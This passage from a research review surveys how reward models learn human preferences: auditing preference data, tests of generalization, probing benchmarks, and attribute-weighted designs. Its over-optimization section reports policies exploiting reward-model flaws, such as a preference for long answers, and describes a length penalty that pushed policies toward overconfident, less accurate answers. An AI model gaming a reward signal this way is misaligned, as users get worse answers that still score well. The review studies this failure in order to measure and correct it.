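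Movva and colleagues did find one such difference in Community Alignment. Most annotators preferred lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs, and adjusting this one weight for each person slightly improved predictions. The two results are compatible because one well-chosen number per person is much easier to estimate than the eight that Eldagla and colleagues normally used.

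Their shared weights still fail to predict about a third of choices. Inconsistent annotators may account for much of this, but interactions may too. The method adds up features, so it can represent an interaction only if the original reward model already has a feature for it.

### Predictors and reasons

A model can predict people's choices almost perfectly without learning anything about what they care about. Eldagla and colleagues found this when they reran the published code of an earlier method for learning individual preferences. The code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a programming list, with brackets and quotation marks around it. The model was about 98% accurate because it could detect the brackets. With the formatting fixed, accuracy fell to about 59%.

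Naming what a model has learned is also unreliable. Eldagla and colleagues compared their shared weights with 11 concepts, such as confidence and factuality, each defined by pairs of answers that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written to differ in that concept. Seven matched better than chance, though all the matches were weak. They then defined six concepts twice, giving two different models identical instructions. The two versions had an average similarity of 0.67, on a scale from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (the same direction), but the two versions of "repetition" were weakly opposed (−0.25). When the researchers fitted the weights separately to two halves of the users, the two sets of weights had a similarity of only 0.37, yet the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.92. Quite different explanations can therefore fit people's choices about equally well.

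The features an audit identifies also depend on its method. Movva and colleagues compared their method with Inverse Constitutional AI, in which a language model reads individual comparisons and proposes principles. Of each method's top 50 features across five datasets, 43 from Movva and colleagues' method helped predict choices, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI missed the preference for unsafe answers on Chatbot Arena, but it found some useful principles that their method had missed.

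Some Community Alignment annotators explained their choices in writing, which allows a more direct check of the audit. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the roughly four features active in the pair being compared. But 33.3% matched at least one of four randomly chosen inactive features, so a match is only modest evidence that the audit found the annotator's reason. The explanations may also be wrong, since people often can't say accurately why they chose something.

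Movva and colleagues caution that their features are correlated with choices and may not have caused them. This may not matter for predicting what a reward model will learn, since the model can learn from a feature whatever the voters' reasons were. They trained a reward model on the Chatbot Arena data and tested whether it could pick the safe answer out of four. It succeeded 8.9% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. After they reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons in which the refusal feature was strongest, it succeeded 46.2% of the time, with no measurable loss on the other tests.

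The right label depends on the question, so reversing labels would not be enough to correct the sustainability result. Annotators would have to compare answers that differ only in whether they mention sustainability, both for prompts where it is relevant and for prompts where it isn't.

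## Tests of reward models on tradeoffs

On comparisons like those in their training data, reward models reproduce annotators' priorities fairly well, as Buyl and colleagues found. But developers also use them to score answers unlike any that annotators have judged. How well this works depends on what is new about the answers, and four different things can be new:

- **Prompts.** A reward model that learned from replies about chest pain has to score replies about a lump under the skin.
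- **Combinations of familiar considerations.** The model has seen false replies and reassuring replies, but never a reply that is both.
- **Priorities.** The considerations are familiar but their weights are not, for example because the person asking is a doctor who has no use for comfort.
- **Considerations.** Something that never varied in training now matters, such as whether a reply reveals another patient's records.

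Researchers call all of these generalization, but success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. Interactions matter most when considerations appear in new combinations, because a reward model that only adds up the considerations will misjudge those combinations.

### A test with known values

In an ideal test, researchers would write the value system themselves so they knew the right answer to every comparison. They would generate comparisons from it, withhold some combinations of considerations, train a reward model on the rest, and test it on the withheld combinations. Comparing this model with a second one trained on every combination would show whether its errors came from the gap in its data or from the difficulty of the task.

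The choice of which combinations to withhold matters, because if an interaction occurs only in the withheld cases, no learner can infer it from the comparisons, and the test measures only how the model guesses. A fairer test would include a rule that also applies to cases in the training data. Suppose that warmth, humor and reassurance each improve an accurate reply but make an inaccurate one worse. The training data could include inaccurate replies that are warm or funny, but none that are reassuring. A reward model that scored a reassuring inaccurate reply below a plain inaccurate one would have learned the rule, while one that scored it higher would have treated reassurance as a fixed bonus. Some of the rules should also be arbitrary, because a language model may already know from pretraining that false reassurance is harmful.

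No published experiment appears to have run this test on a language reward model. The nearest ones each lack an essential part.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) assigned values to simulated annotators but withheld no combinations of those values. They defined 13 features that a program can measure, such as an answer's length, its number of adverbs, and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each annotator likes or dislikes each feature and prefers the answer with the higher total score, so there are 8,192 possible annotators. The researchers trained a small Google Gemma model on 60,829 comparisons. The model had to learn its own useful features and a set of weights for each annotator.

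After seeing ten choices by each of 500 new simulated annotators, the model predicted about 70% of their other choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with ten examples in the prompt, did no better than chance. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to each new annotator didn't help either, which suggests that training on pooled choices hadn't preserved the features that distinguish one annotator from another. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a new annotator's weights from a few choices if values are additive. It didn't test values that interact, because every simulated annotator chose by adding up weighted values.

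*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (2022) built a non-additive value system into a simulated agent, though the task did not involve language. The agent had ten objectives in strict order and used each one only if the options were about equal on all the earlier ones. When the researchers fitted models with one to ten objectives, each added objective improved the predictions less than the one before. If two options tie on any given objective 30% of the time, the tenth objective affects only about 2 in 100,000 comparisons. A test on random comparisons would therefore hardly show whether a model had learned the tenth objective.

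*Deep Sets for Generalization in RL* (2020) tested agents on combinations withheld from training, in a toy world with 256 goals. An agent that had learned about grasping a green tree and a red cat might have to recognize that it had grasped a red tree. The meaning of "red tree" follows from "red" and "tree", whereas a learner can understand both "inaccurate" and "reassuring" without knowing that reassurance becomes a fault when combined with inaccuracy.

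### When the priorities change

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested whether reward models adjust to what a prompt calls for. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers that differed in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. They then wrote four prompts, each best suited to a different answer. In one task, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition of armed robbery, and another asks for an explanation suited to teenagers at a community safety workshop.

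Because the same four answers go with all four prompts, a reward model that always favored one style would rank them the same way every time. It would choose the right answer for exactly one prompt in four and get half of the pairwise comparisons right. The best of the 24 reward models in the study got 69.97% of the pairs right, and the best at choosing among all four answers succeeded 49.27% of the time. So the best models do adjust their priorities to the prompt, but not reliably. One model trained by direct preference optimization scored 55% on pairs and 31% on choosing among all four, only slightly better than a fixed preference would.

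The adjustment also depends too much on wording. Zhou and Li paraphrased each prompt twice, and the model with the best pairwise accuracy ranked the four answers identically under all three wordings only 58% of the time. This measure is strict, since even swapping the two worst answers counts as a failure. A much larger language model that wrote out its rankings was consistent only 16% of the time.

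These results are relevant to how values interact, because how much a plain style matters depends on who is asking. However, style is easier to see than a false medical claim. Language models also wrote all the prompts and answers. Zhou and Li inspected a fifth of the tasks by hand, but they don't report how often ordinary users would choose the intended answer.

A few examples of a person's choices may not be enough to convey new priorities. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that a standard transformer, the usual design for language models, has a persistent systematic error when it infers an unfamiliar person's values from such examples. Adding the time the person took over each choice allowed the model to adapt, which supports Xing's suggestion that developers record response times. Stating the priorities doesn't fully solve the problem either. In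 *Omni-Reward* (2025), accuracy fell by 26.32% for GPT-4o mini and 18.50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the stated criteria conflicted with the model's own preferences.

### Looking for considerations inside a reward model

A reward model's last layer turns a long list of numbers, which represents the prompt and answer, into one score. In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested which considerations this list contains information about. They replaced the last layer with a simple classifier, called a probe, and froze the rest of the model. They then trained the probe to predict how annotators had rated an answer on one consideration. If the probe does well on new answers, the list must contain information about that consideration.

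Their benchmark, MRMBench, has a probe for each of six considerations: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The easy version has two labels for each, such as "harmful" and "harmless", and the hard version adds a label in between. The table shows what percentage of labels the probes predicted correctly for some of the models. All rows but the last are for the hard version.

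| Consideration | GPM (Llama 3.1, 8B) | Eurus 7B | Tulu 2 DPO 13B | Llama 3.1 8B baseline | UltraRM 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 87.3 | 79.8 | 70.1 | 75.6 | 48.0 |
| Helpfulness | 71.8 | 72.8 | 68.6 | 64.1 | 69.5 |
| Correctness | 51.5 | 47.0 | 43.8 | 46.5 | 47.1 |
| Coherence | 68.6 | 72.6 | 71.2 | 67.6 | 72.6 |
| Complexity | 59.6 | 59.3 | 61.3 | 56.1 | 59.7 |
| Verbosity | 63.0 | 65.3 | 66.6 | 61.9 | 62.1 |
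| Average, hard version | 67.0 | 66.1 | 63.6 | 62.0 | 59.8 |
| Average, easy version | 79.6 | 78.4 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 74.4 |

No model did best on everything. GPM led on harmlessness and correctness, Eurus on helpfulness, and Tulu on complexity and verbosity. Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models have difficulty capturing several considerations at once, and suggest that the training data may underrepresent some of them or that the training method may not balance them well.

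Some of the high scores probably mean little. On the easy version, five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, most likely because about 91% of the test answers had the same label and the probes always predicted it.

The benchmark also can't show how a reward model combines considerations. The list of numbers for a chest-pain reply might encode both its accuracy and its reassurance perfectly, while the last layer just adds the two. Such a model would get full marks on both probes and still prefer the false comfort to the empty reply. *Multi-Crit* (2025), a benchmark for AI judges that handle images as well as text, comes closer to testing tradeoffs. It records which answer people preferred on each criterion, and in 315 of its 425 prompts the criteria favor different answers. Its metrics check whether a judge detects these conflicts and gets the separate verdicts right, but they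 don't assess its overall verdict.

Huo and colleagues also trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons and used each to train a policy. For every consideration, the correlation between probe accuracy and the policy's win rate was above 0.8. But more training data would probably improve both, so the correlation doesn't show that the policies improved because the reward models represented a consideration better.

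### High scores and good training

Most benchmarks check a reward model's choices rather than its internal representation. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unpublished requests from real users. In five of its six parts, the reward model must score the one right answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. These parts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and following precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

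The sixth part, called Ties, has questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, with smaller gaps among the right answers than between right and wrong. This is worth testing because training can turn a reward model's small, arbitrary preference for red over green into a fixed habit in the AI.

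Skywork-Reward-V2, an open reward model built on Llama 3.1, had the highest average in the published results, at 84.1%. It scored 98.4% on staying on topic and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a judge, averaged 79.5%.

These scores mostly measure whether a reward model can recognize a correct answer to a new prompt. The benchmark contains few tradeoffs, in places by design. For precise instructions, Malik and colleagues checked by hand that following the instruction had not made the answer worse in some other way. This makes the right answer clear, but it removes cases where one good quality comes at the expense of another.

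Reward models that differ widely on RewardBench 2 score much closer together on subjective questions. In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025), seven reward models scored between 59.0% and 84.1% on RewardBench 2, but between 60.0% and 68.7% on everyday subjective tasks. Since annotators often disagree with one another, the best of these models may have been close to the highest achievable score.

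Malik and colleagues also tested whether their benchmark predicts how useful a reward model will be. When 113 reward models were each used to pick the highest-scoring of 16 answers, the correlation between their benchmark scores and results on other tasks was 0.87. The benchmark was a weaker predictor for reinforcement learning, which the team tested by using 17 reward models to train the same starting policy. The weakest reward models gave poor results, but most of those that scored between 49.8% and 68.5% worked about equally well. Some of the highest scorers did much worse because they were built on a different base model from the policy or trained on different prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a benchmark is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

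### Over-optimization

Part of the trouble is that a benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, while training changes which answers the policy writes. Suppose the reward model mistakenly gives one answer in 1,000 a very high score. A test on randomly chosen answers would rarely include one. But if a developer generates 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, the developer will keep one of these mis-scored answers about 1.6% of the time. With 1,000 answers, that rises to about 63%.

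A policy's score from a reward model can keep rising while its answers get worse, which is called over-optimization. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton did early work on this in 2022. Developers now know many of the reward model flaws that policies exploit, such as a preference for long answers, and try to correct them one at a time.

Correcting one flaw can make another worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against Skywork-Reward-V2 and changed the reward to

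score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

where a token is a word or part of a word and λ sets the price of length. They ran the training four times at each of three prices: 0, 4 and 8. With the penalty, answers became shorter, as the researchers intended, but they also expressed more confidence, and accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem. Without the penalty, confidence and open-ended accuracy stayed at their original levels, which shows that the penalty caused the change.

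The penalty is an additive correction because it subtracts the same amount for every token in every answer. Padding deserves that deduction, but a sentence that admits uncertainty may not. The experiment shows the danger of adjusting one weight without checking the others, though it doesn't establish whether the policy lost accuracy by dropping admissions of uncertainty.

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a correction that works from one that goes too far or shifts the problem to another feature. This holds even if the testers know the true value of every answer, because the difference lies in what the policy writes after training. They examined 30 published studies of corrections, and none reported enough evidence to tell which of these outcomes had occurred. They recommend measuring length, confidence, flattery and correctness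 in answers produced under optimization, starting from at least two different policies. Developers can also combine several reward models, though *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) notes that this leaves fewer exploitable blind spots but does not eliminate them.

### What the base model fills in

A reward model has to score answers even when the comparisons it was trained on don't settle a tradeoff. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that these scores depend partly on the language model the reward model was built on. They had ten leading open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom",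 while those built on Google's Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever.

The underlying language models differed in the same way before anyone had turned them into reward models. To compare them, Christian and colleagues scored each word as

average probability × log(probability under Llama / probability under Gemma)

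The logarithm is the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama, according to the relation used in direct preference optimization. Multiplying it by the average of the two models' probabilities gives little weight to words that neither model is likely to produce. "Freedom" scored higher than "love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

The researchers then trained new reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical comparisons. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. On another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference, and that many did not close the gap between either model and a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen. A Llama and Gemma pair that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still differed strikingly,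 though the training method was designed to preserve the base model's language abilities and may have preserved its values too.

People don't agree on whether love is greater than freedom, and preference datasets probably contain few comparisons that bear on the question. The experiment therefore tests a tradeoff that the data leave almost entirely open. It's harder to say how much the base model affects the scores of full-length answers, because most of the evidence comes from single words. But Malik and colleagues found that the base model mattered much more than the preference data for scores on mathematics, so its influence isn't limited to unusual questions.

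This influence can be useful if it supplies an interaction missing from the comparisons. But the values behind that interaction then come from the base model's developers and training text, and the annotators may not share them.

### Considerations missing from training

Reward models for robots can judge poorly when their training data contain too few failures. These models score how well a robot in a video follows an instruction. *Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) compared three of them with human evaluators on seven kinds of task. When the robots picked up and placed objects, the models ranked 72% to 77% of pairs of attempts in the same order as people did. On tasks with tools, such as erasing a whiteboard, the figure was only 52% to 62%, where guessing would give 50%.

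In one video, a robot has to lift a lid with two hands and put it on a table without hitting a bowl. It gets the lid to the table but knocks the bowl on the way, and all three models give it high scores. Tian and colleagues attribute such errors to training data that consist mainly of successful attempts. In successful attempts, progress toward the goal and good execution go together, so a model can learn to reward progress alone. Giving one of the models videos of real failures as examples improved its agreement with people.

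Reward models are far more accurate on language benchmarks than in this near-chance result. Bad answers are easy to produce, and every comparison includes a rejected one. The harder robot tasks may also be harder to see clearly, so poor perception could explain some of the decline. The same kind of error may still occur in language. An answer can address every part of a question, as the robot moved the lid all the way to the table, and still contain a dangerous dosage. A reward model learns to penalize that fault from rejected answers only if some of them contain it.

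*Generalization Analogies* (2023) provides more encouraging evidence from language, though from older models. Each of its 69 tests trained a reward model on one kind of data and tested it on another. LLaMA reward models did remarkably well even when the two kinds were very different, partly because they preferred text to which a language model assigns high probability, and such text was often the better answer. That shortcut would fail on a fluent, familiar-sounding falsehood such as "It's nothing. Get some rest."

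Recognizing an unfamiliar case may be easier than judging it correctly. Huo and colleagues measured how far each answer's internal representation was from typical examples of their six considerations. During reinforcement learning, they ignored the scores of answers that were far from all six. The policy's win rate was 62.5%, compared with 57.3% for ordinary training and 54.3% when they discarded the same number of answers at random. This method might detect a new consideration, but it would probably miss a new combination of old ones, since a falsely comforting answer resembles familiar examples of both comfort and error.

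Of the four kinds of generalization, researchers have tested new prompts most thoroughly, and reward models do well on them when one answer is clearly right. With new priorities, the best models get about 70% of comparisons right. For missing considerations, indirect evidence suggests that models fall back on shortcuts or on the base model's values. New combinations of interacting considerations remain untested in language. Researchers could test them inexpensively with Barreto and colleagues' simulated annotators by making the liking for one feature depend on the presence of another and keeping some combinations out of the training data.

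## Training experiments that score each consideration separately

An ordinary reward model has to infer from overall choices which considerations mattered. Some researchers instead obtain a separate judgment of each consideration, an approach called decomposition. A formula called an aggregation rule, most commonly a weighted sum, then combines the separate scores into one.

### What a weighted sum can represent

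In the usual design, each attribute, such as correctness or verbosity, has its own scoring head, which computes a weighted sum of the numbers that represent the prompt and answer inside the network. A final step combines the attribute scores:

overall score = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + wₖ × scoreₖ

The weights can be the same for every prompt or depend on the prompt.

If the weights are fixed, an ordinary reward model with the same network can represent everything this design can. Each attribute score is a weighted sum of the numbers the network produces, so a weighted sum of attribute scores is too, and an ordinary last layer could compute it directly. Any benefit must come from training the network on the extra judgments, from needing fewer comparisons, or from letting people read and adjust the separate scores.

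In the chest-pain example, a positive fixed weight on reassurance ranks the false comfort above the empty reply, and a negative one ranks the blunt truth above the kind one. Weights that depend on the prompt don't help, because all four replies answer the same prompt and so get the same weights. Such weights can represent an interaction between the prompt and the answer, such as reassurance counting for less when the person asking is a doctor, but not an interaction between two features of the same answer.

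The exception is when the attributes include a broad one such as helpfulness, as many lists do. Annotators who rate helpfulness will probably give the false comfort a low rating, so a helpfulness head could learn the interaction. But the interaction is then hidden inside one of the scores, and the reward model still has to learn it from broad judgments.

ArmoRM is the best-known reward model with prompt-dependent weights. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* and built it on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They call fixed weights "too rigid" because safety should count for a lot when a prompt could easily lead to a dangerous answer but hardly matters for a mathematics problem. They trained ArmoRM in two stages. First, 19 heads learned to predict ratings from eight datasets. Unlike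 comparisons, ratings record how much better one answer is than another. Then a small network called a gate learned from pairwise comparisons how to turn a prompt into 19 weights. The weights can't be negative, so if reassurance were one of the attributes, the gate could at best give it a weight of zero and score the false comfort the same as the empty reply.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, while the Bradley–Terry reward model whose network it reused scored 83.6. Its largest gains were on reasoning (86.4 to 97.3) and difficult chat questions (65.1 to 76.8), and it scored slightly lower on ordinary chat. The gate's contribution is unclear, because ArmoRM also learned from the ratings and the published results don't include a version with fixed weights.

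### Learning from less data

In an early experiment, *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) directly compared separate feedback with overall choices. Annotators read long answers to factual questions and marked three kinds of error: irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable statements, and missing information. The team trained a reward model for each kind and combined the three with fixed weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. The same annotators also compared answers overall. Each task took about six minutes per question.

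The reward model for missing information picked the more complete answer 70.9% of the time, whereas the one trained on overall choices predicted those choices 57.2% of the time. The researchers then trained a policy on each kind of feedback. On 200 test questions, the policy trained on separate errors gave the more complete answer 19.5% of the time and the less complete one 9.5% of the time, and it made fewer factual errors. Annotators also preferred its answers overall on 61 questions and the other policy's on 49, with the rest tied, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

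The annotators' marks showed both the kind of each error and its location, so the experiment also changed two things at once. In another test, Wu and colleagues used only one kind of error, toxicity, and scored either each sentence or the whole text. Measured toxicity was 0.130 with whole-text scoring and 0.081 with sentence scoring. Some of the improvement in the question-answering experiment may therefore have come from locating the errors rather than separating them by kind.

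Compositional preference models score each consideration separately without extra work from annotators. In *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) had a language model rate each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as factual correctness and readability, and added length as a fourteenth. They then used logistic regression to find the 14 weights that best predicted annotators' choices. To test the weighted scores, they generated 16 answers to a prompt, picked the one with the highest weighted score, and had Claude 2 compare it with one chosen at random from the 16.

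On Anthropic's dataset, the compositional model's picks won 74.2% of the time when Google's Flan-T5 rated the features and 81.0% when GPT-3.5 did. Picks from an ordinary reward model built on Flan-T5 and trained on the same comparisons won 58.8% of the time. The compositional models were also more stable. Two of them trained on different comparisons gave consistent scores once each had seen about 500 comparisons.

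They were also harder to over-optimize. In this test, another reward model stood in for the annotators' true values, labeling the training comparisons and later scoring the answers that each trained model picked from larger and larger sets. As the sets grew, the Flan-T5 version's scores had a rank correlation with the stand-in's of 0.926 on Anthropic's data and 0.928 on a dataset of Reddit replies. The ordinary reward model's correlations were only 0.665 and 0.057.

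However, most of the improvement in win rate came from using what the language model had already learned instead of training a new judge on a small dataset. Decomposition contributed less, since responses chosen using only Flan-T5's helpfulness ratings won 70.7% of the time, and adding the other 13 features raised that by 3.5 points, about the size of the measurement error. Six features did slightly better than all 14. An ordinary reward model trained on much more data won 82.9% of the time, which suggests that the compositional models' advantage shrinks as comparison data grows.

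Annotators can also say which features influenced a choice. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a game where people chose between two mushrooms that varied in six features, such as color and smell. People also said which mushroom they preferred on each feature and described the features that had mattered to their choice. The researchers treated any feature a person didn't mention as irrelevant to that choice, and created more comparisons by swapping irrelevant features between the two mushrooms while keeping the choice the same. If the mushrooms differ on five irrelevant features, one choice yields 31 extra comparisons.

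In simulations with perfect answers, the reward model learned fastest when it had both the feature preferences and the swaps. The gain over training on choices alone was largest when only one of the six features mattered, as expected, because there is nothing to swap when every feature matters. If people usually care about only a few features at a time, the method could save many comparisons.

A study with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, produced similar results. But the researchers taught participants the scoring rules and how to calculate with them, so the study shows that people can report a rule they have just learned, which is easier than identifying their own reasons. People who described the important features didn't take significantly longer than those who only chose, though with groups of 12 the study could have missed a sizable difference.

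The method assumes that values are additive, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption can fail. Someone may prefer a football to a basketball without caring about size or bounciness in themselves. Likewise, people can't say whether they prefer more reassurance if their preference depends on whether the reassurance is true.

Interactions also make it risky to treat unmentioned features as irrelevant. Suppose an annotator prefers the empty reply to the false comfort and gives the second reply's reassurance as the reason. Neither reply is accurate, so the annotator doesn't mention accuracy. If the method could give an unmentioned feature any value, it could make both replies accurate and keep the annotator's choice, which would teach the reward model to prefer a blunt truth to a kind one. Peng and colleagues avoid this particular mistake by swapping only values that appear in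 the original pair.

### Training on ratings and comparisons together

People find it harder to rate an answer on several attributes than to choose between two answers, so high-quality ratings are scarce. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, use both kinds of data to train one network with two output heads. One head learns from pairwise comparisons through the Bradley–Terry formula, and the other learns to predict ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity. Training reduces the sum of the two heads' errors, and the two datasets don't have to contain the same answers.

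The two parts help each other because training either one changes the network they share. Predicting ratings teaches the network to represent differences in quality that a win or loss doesn't describe. The more plentiful comparisons train it to tell better answers from worse ones, so the attribute head needs fewer ratings.

The attribute head gained most from training on both comparisons and ratings. For a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, trained on 40,000 comparisons and 20,000 rated answers, averaging the attribute scores gave 79.9% on RewardBench, compared with 66.0% after training on the ratings alone. The comparison head also improved, from 64.2% to 71.0% for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and the same data.

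A 7-billion-parameter version with prompt-dependent weights scored 89.0%, effectively tying with a 70-billion-parameter model trained on the same ratings, which scored 88.8%. An 8-billion-parameter version matched ArmoRM's average of 90.4% on the benchmark's four main parts, using 20,000 rated answers, while ArmoRM used 585,400.

The researchers also trained policies against these reward models and used a larger reward model in place of human judges to score them. The scores rose at first and then fell with an ordinary reward model, a sign of over-optimization, but kept rising with the jointly trained model. Training the two heads as separate models and combining their scores was less reliable. In one test of picking the best answer, the weak attribute model made the combination worse than the comparison model alone.

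The joint model's comparison head did about as well alone as when averaged with the other head. This is encouraging for values that interact, because it shows that separate ratings can improve a reward model whose final score isn't a sum of attributes. The comparison head can use anything the shared network represents, including a feature specific to false comfort if there is one. But the tests used new prompts rather than new combinations of considerations, so they don't show whether the network learned such features.

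Zhang, Liu and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, a high score from the comparison head guarantees a minimum average score across the attributes. The main assumption is that answers with better ratings also tend to win comparisons. The guarantee doesn't apply to any single attribute, because an average is compensatory, meaning that a gain on one attribute can make up for a failure on another. For example, an answer with full marks on four attributes and none on correctness still averages 80%.

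### Where the attributes come from

A reward model that adds up attribute scores leaves out any consideration that has no score. Wu and colleagues had no category for tone, for instance, so a rude answer with no other faults would have received the highest score. Several groups have therefore tried to find attributes automatically.

In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare sample answers and propose features that distinguished them. After removing duplicates, the researchers selected features by how much they helped another language model reproduce the answers, not by how well they predicted annotators' choices. GPT-4 then rated answers on each feature, and the researchers fitted weights the same way Go and colleagues did. In the table, accuracy is the share of annotators' choices that the model predicted, and win rate is how often GPT-4 Turbo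 preferred the model's pick to a random answer.

| Features | Accuracy, Anthropic data | Accuracy, Reddit data | Win rate, Anthropic data | Win rate, Reddit data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go and colleagues' 14 | 68.9% | 65.9% | 81% | 56.2% |
| 5 automatic | 63.6% | 61.9% | 83% | 65.1% |
| 14 automatic | 65.5% | 65.8% | 82% | 68.5% |
| 50 automatic | 68.1% | 67.9% | 80% | 55% |

Automatic features came close to the expert-written ones on the Anthropic data and beat them on the Reddit data. Adding features covered more considerations and made predictions more accurate, but it didn't lead to better picks. On the Reddit data, the model with 50 features was the most accurate but had the lowest win rate, perhaps because the additional weights fitted noise.

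Another method extracts attributes from the comparisons themselves. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used an existing network to turn each answer in 550,000 comparisons into a list of numbers, then subtracted the rejected answer's list from the chosen answer's. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Each direction becomes a scoring head. To adapt to a new user, the method gives more weight to the heads that best predict a small sample of that user's choices.

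Some of the heads contained information that a single score had missed. With a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model, a single trained head was right in 50.6% of tests for user-friendliness and 69.0% for humor, while the best of the first 100 heads reached 79.8% and 96.4%. Picking the best of 100 after seeing the results exaggerates the improvement, because each attribute had only a little over 80 test examples. If 100 heads guessed at random, independently of each other, the best would be expected to get about 64% right, which is far too low to explain the result for humor.

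But a direction is not the same as a consideration. One direction did best on both humor and user-friendliness, and another did best on both storytelling and linguistic creativity. The method also requires the directions to be at right angles to each other, and there is no reason to expect that of people's considerations. Adding the heads together with fixed weights produces another single head, so adapting to a user means finding new weights.

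*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a much longer list. The list comes from a sparse autoencoder, the type of network that Movva and colleagues used to audit preference data. In the larger model, the autoencoder describes each answer with at most 192 of 65,536 features. The reward model learns one fixed weight for each feature from ordinary comparisons, and GPT-4o writes descriptions of the features. One feature responds to ethical considerations such as privacy and respect. Changing its weight does not affect the scores of answers in which it is inactive.

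With so many features, one might respond specifically to false comfort, in which case a fixed weighted sum could get the chest-pain example right. The network would then have found the kind of redescription that philosophers have proposed. However, the autoencoder learns features that help it reconstruct the language model's internal numbers, and these needn't correspond to distinctions that matter morally.

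### What the weights mean

Developers can adjust the weight on each score, but changing one weight affects other qualities too, and someone still has to decide which balance is right. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, the policy's answers became more relevant but about a third shorter, and the share of sentences that the factuality model judged correct fell from 86% to 76%. When the team removed the relevance score, the policy copied long passages from its sources.

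Weights learned from annotators' choices don't reliably show what the annotators care about. Go and colleagues fitted weights to the same choices twice, once using ratings from GPT-3.5 and once using ratings from Flan-T5. Readability had a weight of 0.184 with GPT-3.5's ratings and −0.120 with Flan-T5's. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.246 with GPT-3.5's ratings and 0.037 with Flan-T5's.

The two models may rate the same feature differently, but correlation between features is probably also part of the explanation. Most of the 14 features tend to rise and fall together. If two scores were always equal, weights of 0.4 and 0 would make the same predictions as weights of 0.2 and 0.2, or 1 and −0.6. But for an answer that was good on one feature and bad on the other, with scores of 1 and −1, the three sets of weights would give totals of 0.4, 0 and 1.6. The data therefore provide the least evidence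 about how to weigh features when they conflict.

Most of ArmoRM's 19 attribute scores were strongly correlated with verbosity, so any set of non-negative weights would favor long answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute score, chosen so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. This removes the bias on average, but each attribute's multiple is the same whether or not a question needs a long answer.

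The weights are even harder to interpret if the attributes have no names. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) introduces such a model and calls its scoring heads "experts". The experts learn only from pairwise comparisons, and a gate sets their weights according to the prompt. Penalties during training encourage the gate to use few experts for each prompt but all of them across many prompts. They also discourage experts from making similar judgments. Researchers then describe each expert by looking at the prompts for which it has the most weight.

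Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, which appeared in August, object that this shows which prompts an expert handles, but not how it judges the answers. An expert with a high weight on medical questions might favor accuracy, reassurance or length. They propose measuring how much the expert contributes to the difference between two answers:

contribution = weight × (expert's score for A − expert's score for B)

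An expert with a weight of 0.7 that scores two answers 0.1 apart contributes 0.07 to the difference between their total scores. An expert with a weight of 0.2 that scores them 2 apart contributes 0.4, so it has much more influence on the choice despite its lower weight.

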